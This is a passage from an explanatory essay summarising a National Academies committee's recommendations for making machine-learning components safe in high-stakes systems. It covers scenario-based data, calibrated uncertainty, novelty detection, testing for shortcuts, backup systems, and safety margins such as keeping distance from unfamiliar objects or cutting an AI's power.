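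It therefore wants changes both to the learned components and to the systems around them:

- **Data.** A learned component has no written specification except its training examples. Designers should divide the conditions of use into scenarios, collect data for each, and require lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm. Ordinary training favours common cases over rare ones.
- **Uncertainty.** A component should report how uncertain it is about each input, and those reports should match its actual error rate. A car could then slow down and take more pictures when it cannot identify an object.
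- **Novelty.** Systems need an "outer loop" that detects new kinds of input, collects data on them, and retrains and retests the component.
- **Testing.** Testers should look for shortcuts, such as a classifier that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A separate team should decide what test data to collect, so that it does not simply repeat the designers' oversights.
- **Backups.** The system should detect likely mistakes and switch to something more reliable. Radar, for example, may work when a camera fails.

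Some of these protections could fail for the same reasons as the component they protect. For example, a car may use computer vision to check whether it is in fog and should not drive, but that check can be wrong for the same reasons as the rest of its vision. The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to large language models, so mathematical proof cannot yet make up for this weakness. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute (2026) still considered machine learning's benefits sharply limited by the difficulty of integrating it into safety-critical applications.

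The committee also calls for a new engineering discipline, because safety engineering and machine learning take opposite approaches to design. The committee's chair, George Pappas, explains in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, while machine-learning researchers want models that work everywhere. Restriction is practical for Byrnes's car, because its owner can keep it on the dry track. Developers can likewise limit an AI system's tools, users and tasks, but they give up some of the generality that makes it valuable.

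The National Academies recommend that a car keep a very large distance from an unfamiliar object that seems able to move. This margin works without a model of the object, because no collision can happen until the distance reaches zero. Cutting off an AI's electricity works similarly, because the AI cannot run without it. A cost score offers no such protection, because an output with any score can do harm if the predictor has not learned the feature that makes the output dangerous.
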